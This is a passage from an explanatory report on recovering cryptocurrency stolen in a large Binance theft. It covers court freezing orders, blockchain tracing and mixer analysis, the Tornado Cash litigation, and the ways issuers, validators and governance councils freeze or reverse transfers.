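On November 12 the FBI announced that it had seized more than $1.2 billion of the stolen cryptocurrency. This money was part of the $2.7 billion that companies and the government had already frozen, and the Justice Department had obtained court authorisation to seize or restrain it, according to the Associated Press's *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). In such cases the government usually files for forfeiture, a process for taking ownership of criminal proceeds, and a judge decides who has a legitimate claim. On November 23 the Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) announced an action to forfeit over $1.1 billion, which the department described as part of an effort to help Binance recover the stolen assets.

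Binance also went to court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market, a financial centre with its own courts. After a hearing on November 16, it obtained a worldwide freezing order for up to $6.5 billion. The court made the order against unidentified individuals because nobody had identified the hackers by name. *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto* (Malinga, 2026) reports that the court also made orders against some named defendants who held stolen assets but whom Binance did not accuse of wrongdoing. Exchanges and issuers would receive Binance's continuously updated address list so they could freeze assets as the thieves moved them.

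The order was useful even for tokens that companies had frozen on the first night, because some companies wanted formal legal authority before they would release or return anything. Basis Desk's *Binance Wins Abu Dhabi Court Order to Recover Frozen Hack Assets* (2026) says that the court told 18 companies, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, to keep about $2.85 billion frozen until a hearing on December 1. This must overlap with the money in the US case, because the two amounts add up to more than the total frozen.

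Binance notified the hackers by sending transactions to tens of thousands of wallets, with notices of the orders in English, Korean and Chinese, and reached all but ten. Enforcing the orders is harder. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the bitcoin wallets that received notices held about 21,543 BTC, 85% of it in 19 wallets. Binance knew where nearly all of this bitcoin was and had a court order covering it, but did not have the keys needed to move it. The order might still deter exchanges that follow court orders from accepting the coins.

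Companies were easier to reach. Basis Desk's *ADGM Sets 6-Week Asset Handover in $6.3B Binance Hack* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Cointelegraph report, covers the December 1 hearing. Judge William Stone gave 11 defendants six weeks to hand over assets, which would run to January 12, 2027 if the period started that day. Binance had reached or was close to agreements with five others. One of them, the cryptocurrency project Resolv, returned its disputed assets shortly before the hearing, and Binance dropped its claim. The Arbitrum Foundation had agreed in principle on a settlement covering the assets Arbitrum's Security Council had seized, but had not yet filed the formal order.

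Jurisdiction caused delays even with cooperative companies. One organisation in Singapore asked for a local court order or local police involvement before it would help. Stone gave Binance permission to pursue enforcement there.

### Who has been paid

As of December 2, the customers had their assets back, but Binance had not recovered most of the stolen assets. Binance said it had replaced 98% of the affected assets by October 31 and was still buying the less widely traded ones. By November 19 it said the replacement was complete. It has not confirmed how much of the stolen money it has received. Any assets that companies hand over under the Abu Dhabi orders will stay separate from Binance's own until the court settles who owns them.

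Binance used part of its emergency fund for customers, part of a separate insurance fund for its futures business, and money from its corporate treasury. It hasn't published how much came from each. The emergency fund held 15,000 bitcoin, worth about $1.2 billion in early November, and White put the insurance fund at about $1.3 billion. Even if Binance had emptied both, it would have needed at least $3.7 billion from the treasury to replace 98% of the losses by October 31. If it recovers all the money that companies and governments have frozen, it will still have lost about $3.5 billion.

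Customers got redress mainly because Binance could absorb a multi-billion-dollar loss. They were relying on a company's promise, not a deposit guarantee. Binance published evidence that its reserves covered customers' balances at midnight UTC on October 31, but the crypto research regulation lab points out that such a snapshot can't show whether the whole group is solvent.

Replacing the stolen assets did not undo all the harm either. Binance halted withdrawals after the theft, and Solana and XRP withdrawals were still unavailable the next day. Binance had also frozen deposits, so some customers who had borrowed to trade couldn't add collateral and lost their positions in forced sales. Binance pledged to repay them.

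## How stolen funds are traced, and where the trail breaks

Investigators trace most large thefts in much the same way. They label the address that received the stolen assets, follow every transfer out of it, label the receiving addresses, and repeat. One theft may soon involve thousands of addresses, as the Binance theft did.

Some steps take more than reading the ledger. Investigators have to work out which addresses share an owner. To follow money across a bridge, they may look for a payout of a similar amount on another blockchain at about the same time. Some bridges make this easy with public websites that show both sides of each transfer.

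The trail usually ends at an exchange. Exchanges pool their customers' deposits, so the next coins to leave an exchange's wallets probably belong to someone else. But if the exchange has checked its customer's identity, it can tell the police whose account received the money and may be able to freeze whatever is still there.

Thieves tend to start quickly and then slow down. *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (Global Ledger, 2026) found that in 58% of hacks in the second half of 2025, the stolen funds first moved within 15 minutes. Over all of 2025, the funds took 5.2 days on average to reach their first exchange or mixer. Sypalo and Syrotin report that the average gap between public disclosure and that first deposit grew from 51 hours in early 2025 to 76 hours in early 2026. Investigators therefore often have a few days to warn exchanges, but that time doesn't help them stop assets that nobody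 can freeze.

### Guessing who owns an address

A Bitcoin transaction spends amounts the sender received in earlier transactions, and it must spend each amount in full. Suppose someone has 2 bitcoin at address A and 2 at address B, and wants to pay a shop 3. Ignoring fees, their wallet software spends both amounts, sends 3 bitcoin to the shop and returns the remaining 1 to a new address, C, as change.

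Investigators use two rules to group these addresses. Under the common-input rule, A and B have the same owner, because the transaction needed the secret keys to both. Under the change-address rule, C belongs to that owner too. The ledger doesn't mark which amount was the change, so investigators look for clues. For example, round amounts are more often payments, and wallets often create a new address for change.

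Both rules are inferences. Several people can sign one transaction together, and an exchange may hold the keys to coins that belong to thousands of customers. Investigators also can't use the common-input rule to link an address to its owner's other addresses if the owner never spends coins from them together. On Ethereum, each ordinary transfer comes from a single address, so investigators rely on other clues, such as two addresses receiving their first funds from the same place.

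In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), Möser and Narayanan tested 26 ways of spotting change. To do this, they needed transactions whose change was already known, so they looked for ones where users' later spending had revealed it. If the person in the example later spends the coins at C together with others from A, the common-input rule shows that C was theirs. This gave them 35 million test transactions, though the answers are only as reliable as the common-input rule.

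Most of the clues were rarely wrong but applied to few transactions. A machine-learning model that combined them did much better. Möser and Narayanan then applied the model to about 300 million transactions where the change was unknown, accepting its predictions only when its confidence was at least 99%. At that threshold, the model mistook a payment for change about 0.044% of the time on the test data.

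Across 300 million transactions, that error rate produces roughly 130,000 mistakes. Each mistake merges all the payer's addresses with all the recipient's, and further mistakes can merge that group with others. Möser and Narayanan ended up with a single "owner" of 224 million addresses, which included 113 of the 273 exchanges, gambling sites and other services whose addresses they could check.

Adding a constraint largely fixed this. When the model was confident that a transaction included a payment to someone else, the software could never merge the payer with the recipient. Only seven wrong merges between known services remained, but relaxing the model's threshold to allow a 1% error rate raised the number to 60. Wrong merges are less of a risk for investigators who start from one theft than for someone mapping the whole ledger, because they can check each link by hand, but they still need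 to know how cautious their software is.

### Independent tests and the Bitcoin Fog case

Most commercial tracing software is proprietary, which makes it hard for outsiders to test. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) tested Chainalysis's data using records from three criminal services that police had seized: a mixer called BestMixer and two illegal online markets, Hansa Market and Wall Street Market. By its measure, fewer than 0.5% of Chainalysis's attributions were false positives. *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026) reports that Chainalysis had found 25% of BestMixer's addresses, 79% of Hansa Market's and 95% of Wall Street Market's.

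So when Chainalysis attributes an address to a service like these, it is probably right. The lack of an attribution is much weaker evidence that an address doesn't belong to such a service, especially if the service was built to avoid detection.

Critics argue that the test was too easy. *Hazy Transparency* (2026), an article reposted by MEXC and written by contributors to a court brief against Chainalysis's tools, points out that police had seized all three services long before the study. Chainalysis may therefore have built its software with access to the same data. For their own test, the critics rewrote the activity of ten Tornado Cash pools as Bitcoin transactions and applied the common-input rule. In every pool, the rule wrongly included at least 7% of outside addresses and missed at least 18% of the mixer's own. In four pools, both error rates were over 50%.

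The critics admit that this test was "particularly brutal", because the rule's main assumption doesn't hold for Tornado Cash at all. The test shows that the rule fails when many people combine their funds, which tracing firms already know, but not how often it fails in real investigations. The critics' better point is that an investigator may not know whether the assumption holds for an unfamiliar service.

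These questions had already come up in the prosecution of Roman Sterlingov for running Bitcoin Fog, an early bitcoin mixer. According to L33tz and Baydakova, the US government said the mixer had handled about $336 million in bitcoin, including $78 million related to illegal online markets. Prosecutors relied partly on Chainalysis's tracing software, Reactor. CoinDesk's *Chainalysis Investigations Lead Is Unaware of Scientific Evidence the Surveillance Software Works* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bisbee, who led the company's investigations, could not give the court error rates for Reactor. Sterlingov's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, called the software a "black box algorithm" that relied on "junk science".

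CipherTrace, a rival of Chainalysis, supported part of this criticism in a report that described some of Chainalysis's grouping as impossible to verify and prone to error. The report is quoted in Bitcoin Magazine's *Chainalysis The Theranos of Blockchain Forensics*, an article hostile to Chainalysis.

The judge admitted the evidence anyway. In 2024 a jury convicted Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and other offences, and the judge sentenced him to 12.5 years in prison. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports that an appeals court has since upheld the conviction and found the forensic evidence reliable enough for the jury to hear in this case. The court did not decide how often the software is wrong. *Ghost Clusters*, which gives error rates, came out a year after the conviction.

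### How a mixer breaks the trail

Tornado Cash, the most widely used mixer on Ethereum, keeps every deposit and withdrawal in public view and hides only which deposit paid for which withdrawal. It consists of smart contracts that each run a pool for deposits of one fixed size, such as 1, 10 or 100 ether. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *Clustering Deposit and Withdrawal Activity in Tornado Cash*, describe the steps:

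1. The user's computer generates a random secret and computes a commitment from it. Nobody can work out the secret from the commitment.
2. The user deposits, say, 10 ether along with the commitment, which the contract adds to a public list.
3. Later, the user names a new address and submits a zero-knowledge proof. This proves that the user knows the secret behind one of the commitments on the list without revealing which one.
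4. The contract checks the proof and pays 10 ether to the new address. It also stores a one-time code from the proof, so that nobody can withdraw the same deposit twice.

A new address has no ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and sending it ether from an old address would reveal a link between the two. Users can instead ask a third party, called a relayer, to submit the withdrawal in return for a small share of it.

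If a pool contains *n* deposits and each is equally likely to have funded a withdrawal, an investigator who guesses has a 1/*n* chance of being right. With 1,000 deposits, that is 0.1%.

Users often leak information that improves these odds. If the investigator has good reason to think that the user withdrew within a day of depositing, and only 20 deposits are that recent, the chance of picking the right deposit is 1 in 20. If 8 of those 20 depositors have already been linked to other withdrawals, the chance rises to 1 in 12. Amounts can also connect deposits to withdrawals. If someone makes 37 deposits of 10 ether and a week later 37 withdrawals end up at the same address, the deposits and withdrawals probably belong to the same user.

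Mixer users are easiest to trace when they deposit from an address and later withdraw to the same one. A direct transfer between a deposit address and a withdrawal address is another clue that the same user controls both. *A Tattered Cloak of Invisibility* (2026) applies both clues to Railgun, another Ethereum mixer, and attributes the direct transfers to users topping up a withdrawal address from their other accounts when it runs low.

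Cristodaro and colleagues looked for these leaks in Tornado Cash's records on three blockchains up to August 2024. Reused addresses and direct transfers linked 5% to 13% of withdrawals to deposits, depending on the blockchain. They then matched the remaining deposits with the earliest withdrawals that followed, which linked another 15% to 22%. They report that so many matches would be very unlikely to arise by chance, but an individual match could easily be wrong because another user may have withdrawn first. Timing matches are therefore good for generating leads, but it would be risky to freeze someone's money based on one.

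### Thieves make fewer mistakes

*How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (Fu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examines 27 thefts between 2020 and 2025 in which the thieves sent a total of about $1.1 billion through Tornado Cash or Railgun. Only 1.5% of the thieves' addresses both deposited and withdrew funds, and direct transfers exposed 1.3%. Each of these clues worked in at most 4 of the 27 cases.

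In Cristodaro and colleagues' study, reused addresses alone linked between 4% and 13% of withdrawals from each of Tornado Cash's Ethereum pools. The two studies count different things, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but these techniques seem to expose mostly ordinary users who were careless, which is bad for both privacy and law enforcement.

Investigators may fare even worse in practice than these results suggest. Fu and colleagues could only include thefts where someone had publicly identified at least one deposit and one withdrawal, so their data exclude thieves who left no usable trail after the mixer.

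Thieves behave differently from other users in ways that are harder to avoid. In Fu and colleagues' cases, stolen money typically took 10.5 days to reach the mixer, compared with 2.8 hours for other money. After leaving the mixer, stolen money took 6.7 days to reach an exchange or other service, compared with 2 hours for other money. Almost all the thieves' withdrawal addresses had at most a day of history before they first used the mixer. In the theft from the Harmony bridge, relayers received an average of 81 ether from each of eight 100-ether withdrawals. Fu and colleagues suspect the relayers were working with the thieves.

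They trained a model called MixGuard on patterns like these. On thefts it had not seen in training, about 96% of the transactions it flagged were laundering, and it grouped transactions from the same theft well. In Ethereum data from January 2026, it found four laundering operations together worth more than $15 million, which the researchers then validated. This is the most promising of the methods here because it doesn't require investigators to match each deposit with its withdrawal. But a group of suspicious withdrawals gives investigators only addresses, and thieves can change their habits once they know which patterns the model detects.

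Railgun tries to keep stolen money out by checking deposits against lists of known bad addresses. Fu and colleagues looked up 37 addresses that thieves had used for deposits in three cases and found that the checks had flagged no deposits from 28 of them. The lists update too slowly, and Railgun doesn't recheck earlier deposits or check withdrawals.

Bitcoin users can get a similar effect from a coinjoin. Suppose ten people each put 1 bitcoin into the same transaction, and ten new addresses each receive 1 bitcoin. The ledger shows the addresses on both sides but not who received whose coin. The common-input rule would also wrongly treat all ten people as one owner, so tracing software tries to detect coinjoins and exclude them. Investigators can usually see that stolen money went into a coinjoin, as with the Binance thieves' coinjoins, even if they can't say where it came out.

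### When stolen and clean money mix

Suppose an address holds 30 clean coins, a thief sends it 10 stolen ones, and 20 coins then leave. Ethereum's ledger shows the balance falling from 40 to 20, but not which coins left. Because the coins are interchangeable, there may be no correct answer, so investigators and courts have to choose a rule for deciding how many of the 20 count as stolen.

| Rule | Stolen coins among the 20 that left | Stolen coins among the 20 that stayed |
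|---|---|---|
| First in, first out | 0 | 10 |
| Proportional | 5 | 5 |
| Any taint | 20 | 20 |

Suppose an address holds 30 clean coins, receives 10 stolen ones, and then sends out 20. The first-in, first-out rule treats coins as leaving in the order they arrived, so all 20 count as clean. If the stolen coins had arrived first, 10 of the 20 would count as stolen. Under the proportional rule, a quarter of whatever leaves counts as stolen, because a quarter of the balance was stolen. Under the any-taint rule, everything that has mixed with stolen coins counts as stolen, so all 40 coins do.

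Now suppose the 20 coins went to a car dealer who knew nothing about the theft. The victim could claim none of them, 5 or all 20, depending on the rule. The ledger is the same in each case, so how the loss is divided between the victim and the dealer depends on which rule applies.

Each rule has problems. First in, first out has been part of English law since an 1816 banking dispute, Clayton's Case, and it keeps the total at 10 stolen coins. But it makes the outcome depend on the order in which coins happened to arrive, and a thief who knows the rule can plan around it. The proportional rule also keeps the total at 10 and seems fairer, but after a few more transfers it leaves thousands of people each holding a tiny stolen fraction. The any-taint rule is useful for flagging suspect coins, since it never misses a stolen one, but using it to decide ownership would let victims claim more than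 they lost. If the dealer deposited the 20 coins at an exchange holding 980 others, all 1,000 would count as stolen.

Mixers present the same problem on a larger scale. Global Ledger advises exchanges to treat anything from a mixer as higher risk by default, which is close to using any taint as an alarm. By its count, Tornado Cash received $2.05 billion on Ethereum in 2025, of which about $655 million came from hacks, scams and other high-risk sources. The other two-thirds or so came from sources that Global Ledger did not consider high-risk. Some of that money may still have been stolen, but a rule that treated all of it as stolen would punish many innocent users.

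### Bridges and mixers in the totals

In 2024, thieves sent about half of the money stolen in the 25 largest hacks through mixers and similar privacy services. In 2025, according to Global Ledger, $650 million went through these services, or 16% of all losses. Over $2 billion, about half of the losses, went through bridges.

Most of that difference comes from the Bybit thieves, who sent $1.38 billion through bridges. Without Bybit, bridges handled roughly $630 million, about the same as mixers. Bridges led in the second half of the year, with about $511 million against $311 million for mixers, and Sypalo and Syrotin found that moving between blockchains was still the leading method in early 2026. These figures can overlap because the same money can go through both bridges and mixers.

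Bridges usually break the trail less thoroughly than mixers do. Global Ledger considers tracing unreliable once funds reach a mixer or an exchange, but keeps following them across bridges. Thieves can make the tracing slow and expensive by splitting the money and crossing repeatedly. After stealing about $48 million from the Turkish exchange BtcTurk in August 2025, the hackers used a series of private wallets, coinjoins, two cross-chain services and the Lightning Network. Lightning lets users make bitcoin payments away from the main ledger. The ledger records only when users open and close their payment channels, so even a complete ledger has no record of the payments in between.

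Tornado Cash's share of cases in which hackers used mixers rose from 43% in the first half of 2025 to 74% in the second half. In the first half of 2026, its share was 70% and Railgun's was 27.5%.

### The Bybit theft

TRM Labs' *The Bybit Hack* describes how the firm labelled the thieves' addresses almost immediately after the theft on February 21, 2025, then tracked the money in real time.

Watching the stolen funds did not stop the hackers from laundering them. TRM estimates that they laundered at least $160 million within 48 hours and over $400 million by February 26. They spread the money across many wallets, swapped it on decentralised exchanges and used bridges to turn most of it into bitcoin. Nick Carlsen, TRM's North Korea expert, said they were trying to overwhelm investigators with rapid transactions on many platforms at once.

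TRM says that the theft was too large for traditional mixers, which hide funds among other users' deposits. Tornado Cash, for example, received $2.05 billion in 2025. If the thieves had added their roughly $1.5 billion, their deposits would have been over 40% of the total, which may have been too much to hide well.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published several estimates of how much investigators could still follow:

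| Date in 2025 | Still traceable | Gone dark | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| March 20 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 21 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

The share of stolen funds that had "gone dark" fell before it rose, either because investigators managed to trace some of the money again or because Bybit changed how it counted. "Dark" means that investigators couldn't trace the money at the time, and better methods or a thief's mistake could make some of it traceable again.

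Zhou put the total stolen at about $1.4 billion, so in April investigators could trace roughly $960 million that nobody had frozen. Very little of the stolen money was returned that year, so being able to trace it was not enough to recover it.

Tracing produced evidence that helps connect separate thefts, though this evidence doesn't return any money to the victims. Global Ledger found that some wallets from the Bybit theft appeared again in the July 2025 thefts from two other exchanges, WOO X and BigONE.

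### Tornado Cash in court

There is a good case for letting people use mixers. On a public ledger, anyone who pays you or receives a payment from you can see how much your address holds and follow what you do with it. An employer could see how its staff spend their wages, and a company's competitors could see its suppliers. *Unmixing the mix* (2025), a study of the difficulties mixers cause for criminal investigators, accepts that mixers have legitimate privacy benefits for individuals and businesses. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has said that he used Tornado Cash to donate to Ukraine.

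The case against mixers is that they help thieves, and thieves have used Tornado Cash after some very large thefts. In Fu and colleagues' data, the hackers who robbed the Ronin bridge in 2022 deposited $449 million there.

In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, citing its use by North Korean hackers, which made it illegal for Americans to use. But the developers had given up the power to change its main contracts, so neither they nor the government could switch the contracts off, and people outside the US kept using them.

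Six users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. Sanctions law let the Treasury block foreigners' property, but the court held that contracts that nobody could own, control or change were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. Blockworks' *Appeals court grants motion to dismiss in Tornado Cash suit* reports that another appeals court then ended a separate challenge by Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy group, after both sides asked it to. The government argued that lifting the sanctions had left nothing to decide.

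Global Ledger blames the end of the sanctions for hackers' return to Tornado Cash. The timing fits, but its comparison covers only about 115 hacks involving mixers, and other things changed in the same year. Global Ledger also found that exchanges directly received $278,000 from Tornado Cash before March 2025, or 0.16% of the money leaving it, and $66.7 million, or 4.74%, afterwards. Some of this was presumably legitimate money whose owners had previously been unable to deposit it, but thieves also gained an easier route to cash. The sanctions had given exchanges a reason to refuse money from the mixer, even though they hadn't made that money any easier to trace.

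Prosecutors also charged developers of Tornado Cash. A Dutch court convicted one of them, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to more than five years in prison. In August 2025, a US jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of conspiring to launder money and to violate sanctions. Prosecutors could retry him on both charges.

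## How transfers are frozen or reversed

No one could switch off Tornado Cash's main contracts, but many other transfers run on software that someone still controls. Whoever controls it can sometimes freeze stolen assets, or take them back, without the thief's key.

### Issuers' block lists

Tether's contract for USDT keeps a list of blocked addresses. To freeze an address, the company sends a transaction that adds it to the list, and the contract then rejects any attempt to send USDT from that address. The address can still receive USDT, and its holder can still move other assets, such as ether.

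Tether can also delete a frozen balance. According to BlockSec's *USDT Freeze 2026* (2026), Tether repays victims by destroying the tokens at the thief's address, issuing the same number to itself, and sending those to the victim or to a wallet that a court has chosen. Tether told ICIJ, a consortium of investigative journalists, that it has reissued $1.1 billion of illicitly obtained tokens.

Circle can block addresses too, but it says it has no technical means of cancelling and reissuing tokens. In August 2025 a Wisconsin court ordered it to freeze about 381,000 USDC that a man had lost in an online romance scam, and Circle did so immediately. In December a judge ordered it to cancel those tokens and issue new ones to the sheriff's office. Circle said it couldn't, and prosecutors charged it with a misdemeanour. Circle wants the charge dismissed and also disputes the court's jurisdiction.

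A tracing expert told ICIJ that Circle could simply update its code. Another option may be to freeze the stolen USDC permanently and issue replacements. The freeze would have to be permanent because each USDC is a claim on a dollar of Circle's reserves, and if the originals could still circulate, there would be two claims on the same dollar. Circle says it has reached a general agreement with federal prosecutors on a method of this kind, in which victims would apparently receive new tokens.

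### Exchanges and validators

An exchange holds its customers' keys, so it can freeze stolen assets without a block list by refusing to process a withdrawal. Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a law firm's briefing, describes intercepting stolen assets at exchanges and similar companies as the standard approach in the English courts. This works for any asset, including bitcoin, but only if the thief deposits it with such a company and hasn't yet withdrawn it.

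The computers that run a blockchain can also refuse transactions. On the blockchain Sui, these computers are called validators. Each validator's voting power is proportional to its stake, the coins that it and its supporters have locked up. A transaction needs approval from validators with more than two-thirds of the stake, so a group with just over a third can block it.

On May 22, 2025, a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange that runs on Sui. Blockworks reports that validators updated a configuration file so that their software would reject transactions from the thief's wallet. They did this without a formal vote, and it froze about $160 million. Jakobson says in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* that the thief had been too slow to swap the assets.

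The frozen money was still in the thief's accounts, so validators voted on an upgrade to move it without the thief's signature. According to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*, the vote lasted 48 hours, and validators with nearly 91% of the stake approved the upgrade. The money went to a wallet controlled jointly by Cetus, a security auditor and the Sui Foundation, to be held in trust for Cetus's users.

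This would be much harder on Ethereum, where validators take turns proposing blocks. Even if most validators refuse a thief's transaction, the thief can wait for one that will include it, unless the majority also rejects that validator's block.

### How Arbitrum moved the Kelp thief's ether

On April 18, 2026, a thief used a forged message between blockchains to obtain 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million, from a bridge belonging to the project Kelp DAO. These tokens were supposed to be backed by ether. The thief used them as collateral to borrow ether and moved 30,766 ETH, worth about $71 million, to an address on Arbitrum.

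Contracts on Ethereum control how Arbitrum works. Arbitrum's Security Council has 12 members, and any nine of them can change those contracts in an emergency. Users can send a transaction to Arbitrum directly, signed with their own key, or through an Ethereum contract called the inbox. Arbitrum relies on the inbox to identify the sender of each transaction that arrives through it.

Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes what the council did:

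1. It upgraded the inbox by adding a function that could send a transaction as if it came from any address.
2. It used that function to send the thief's 30,766 ETH to an address from which only Arbitrum's governance process could release it.
3. It restored the original inbox.

All of this happened in a single Ethereum transaction, so either every step took effect or none did. Arbitrum kept running, and no other user's balance changed. The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit* puts the transfer at 11:26pm Eastern time on April 20, about two days after the theft.

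Nine signatures were enough to take the ether, but Arbitrum's governance rules required a wider vote to release it. A legal fight over the money followed.

Most replies to Arbitrum's announcement supported the rescue, but several expressed concern about the power used to carry it out. Robby Greenfield pointed out that the ability to impersonate any address isn't limited to recovering stolen funds. Nine council members could add the function again for another purpose. Another commenter complained that the council had no published criteria for acting and hadn't disclosed whether outside authorities took part in the decision. Arbitrum did say elsewhere that law enforcement had given the council information about the thief's identity.

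Greenfield also considered the council's speed an advantage. The lending service Aave, where the thief had borrowed the ether, relied on a slower governance process and couldn't adjust its risk settings in time.

The council had this power before April, so using it didn't make Arbitrum any less decentralised. But Travers Smith thinks some users may not have known about it. The firm also suggests that courts may now order people who take part in a network's governance to return stolen assets.

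The English High Court has made that kind of order before. After thieves took about $320 million from the Wormhole bridge in 2022, some of the assets ended up in Oasis, a financial application on Ethereum. The court ordered the company behind Oasis to take them back by using a known flaw in its own code. Oasis does not seem to have been designed to allow this, but the court could order it because the company was able to do it.

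The Arbitrum council intervened again after the Binance theft, this time in under four hours. Its experience from the first intervention probably helped. But the council only has power over Arbitrum, and after it took the Kelp thief's ether, the thief moved another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin.

### The DAO and Ethereum's split

In June 2016 a thief exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on Ethereum, and drained about 3.6 million ETH, then worth $50–60 million. The fund's code prevented the thief from withdrawing the ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about what to do. In July, most of the people running the network installed new software that moved the ether into a contract from which investors could claim refunds.

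The new software changed the balances at one chosen block without the thief's signature, but left the record of the theft on the ledger. Some people objected that nobody should override the ledger and kept running the old software, so Ethereum split into two networks with separate ledgers and currencies. The network that refunded investors kept the name Ethereum and became much larger than the other, Ethereum Classic.

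Changing balances this way can recover any asset on a ledger, but most of the network has to agree. It also becomes less fair once the thief has sold the coins, because the new software would take them from people who bought them honestly. Ethereum did not do it after the Bybit theft, although that theft was more than 20 times larger in dollars than the one it had reversed.

### The race against the thief

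For a freeze to work, the following has to be true:

time to detect the theft + time to decide and act < time for the thief to swap into an asset nobody can block.

The methods differ widely in speed and reach:

| Method | Who decides | Speed | What it can't reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer's block list | The issuer | 37 minutes for Tether in the Binance theft | Other assets, including bitcoin and ether |
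| Exchange hold | The exchange | Depends on when the thief makes a deposit | Coins deposited elsewhere or already withdrawn |
| Validators' refusal | On Sui, validators with over a third of the stake | Quick enough to catch about $160 million of $223 million | Assets that have left the network |
| Forced transfer | On Arbitrum, 9 of 12 council members | Two days for Kelp, under four hours for Binance | Assets on other networks |
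| Changing balances | Most of the network | About five weeks for The DAO | Assets on other networks |

The slower methods worked because the thieves didn't or couldn't move the money. The Kelp thief left the ether on Arbitrum for two days, and The DAO's code stopped its thief from moving the money for weeks. Exchanges often have a few days to prepare, but issuers may have only minutes, as when the Binance thief swapped $325 million of USDT before Tether's first freeze.

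An issuer's approval process can also give targets time to move their money. Tether needs several signatures to freeze funds, and anyone can see the proposal before the freeze takes effect. BlockSec studied 8,310 proposals from November 2017 to February 2026 and found that in 449 cases the targets moved money out during this delay, $215.5 million in all. The median time from the proposal to the first such transfer was 77 minutes, and the shortest was 3 seconds. In June 2025 one target moved $37.3 million in under four minutes. In these cases, the public record may have helped the targets avoid the freeze.

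Bitquery's *The Tether Freeze Regime* covers every USDT freeze on Ethereum and Tron up to August 12, 2026. When Tether froze an address within a week of its first incoming payment, 41% of the money the address had received was already gone on Ethereum, and 72% on Tron. When Tether took more than six months, the figures were 88% and 99%.

Bitquery concludes that Tether's success in freezing money depends almost entirely on its speed. But Bitquery measures the delay from when an address first receives any money, which may be long before a theft. If a thief sends stolen tokens to an account that has been in use for a year, Tether could freeze it within minutes and still count as slow. The money that left the account before the freeze would also include ordinary spending. The figures therefore probably exaggerate the effect of delay.

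### Circle and the Drift theft

Sometimes an issuer can freeze stolen tokens but decides not to. On April 1, 2026, thieves took about $285 million from Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain. They had posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences and deposited over $1 million of their own money to win trust. They obtained pre-signed approvals from Drift's Security Council that gave them administrative control. They then listed a worthless token as collateral, removed the withdrawal limits and emptied the vaults in 12 minutes.

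The thieves converted the assets into USDC and moved them off Solana. CryptoSlate's *Circle under fire as $230M in stolen USDC flows unblocked* reports that the tokens passed through Circle's own bridge. Circle declined to freeze them without an order from law enforcement or a court.

Circle freezes tokens only when an appropriate authority legally compels it to. In *When Open Systems Are Tested* (2026), the company argues that this protects all holders from arbitrary or political interference. It accepts that the technology for faster action exists, but says the law doesn't yet properly authorise such action. It wants a "safe harbor" that would legally protect issuers that act quickly under agreed rules. It also argues that trading platforms should have automatic circuit breakers instead of relying on issuers to stop every theft.

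Fortune (2026) reported that Circle's chief executive, Jeremy Allaire, said freezing funds at the company's own discretion would create a "moral quandary". Doing so also carried a legal risk. Gizmodo quotes the cryptocurrency lawyer Gabriel Shapiro as saying he would also have advised Circle against it.

Critics argue that requiring a legal order is too slow when transfers take seconds. Scott Simons, a police detective in Wisconsin, told ICIJ that he had seen more than a dozen cases in which either Circle refused a police request or a court order came too late. Tether grants some police requests without a court order.

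The critics in CryptoSlate's coverage also pointed out that Circle had frozen legitimate accounts in a sealed civil case days before the Drift theft. That freeze is consistent with Circle's rule if a court ordered it, but it suggests that legal process doesn't always protect lawful holders.

Later that month, Drift investors filed a class action against Circle, claiming that it had the authority to freeze the USDC and failed to use it (The Block, *Circle hit with class action lawsuit over alleged inaction*, 2026). In Blockworks' *Frozone of DeFi*, the reporter Carter Pape calls this a new legal theory, because it would turn the ability to freeze tokens into a duty to freeze them in real time. He says no traditional bank has such a duty. If the investors win, issuers might find it safer to freeze any reported address, which would probably mean more wrongful freezes.

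By October, Circle was acting much faster. *Behind Binance Hack, a Reckoning Over Who Controls Crypto* (Weeks and Kharif, 2026) reports that Circle and Tether froze stolen tokens after requests from Binance and the US government.

### What US law requires

The GENIUS Act, a US stablecoin law passed in 2025, requires issuers to have the technical capabilities and procedures to "block, freeze, and reject" transactions that violate federal or state law, and the technology to comply with any lawful order (quoted in CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses FinCEN, OFAC Proposed Rule on Anti-Money Laundering*, 2026). The law takes effect by January 2027 at the latest.

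In April 2026 the US Treasury proposed a rule to put these requirements into practice. The duty to block illegal transactions would cover transfers between people who aren't the issuer's customers, as in the Drift theft. Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) says that issuers would have to be able to seize, freeze or burn tokens when a lawful order requires it. If the final rule keeps that wording, Circle could no longer answer a valid order by saying it had no way to cancel the tokens.

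The proposal would give issuers some protection by requiring them to act on an order only if they could identify the tokens or wallet with "reasonable particularity", according to Mondaq.

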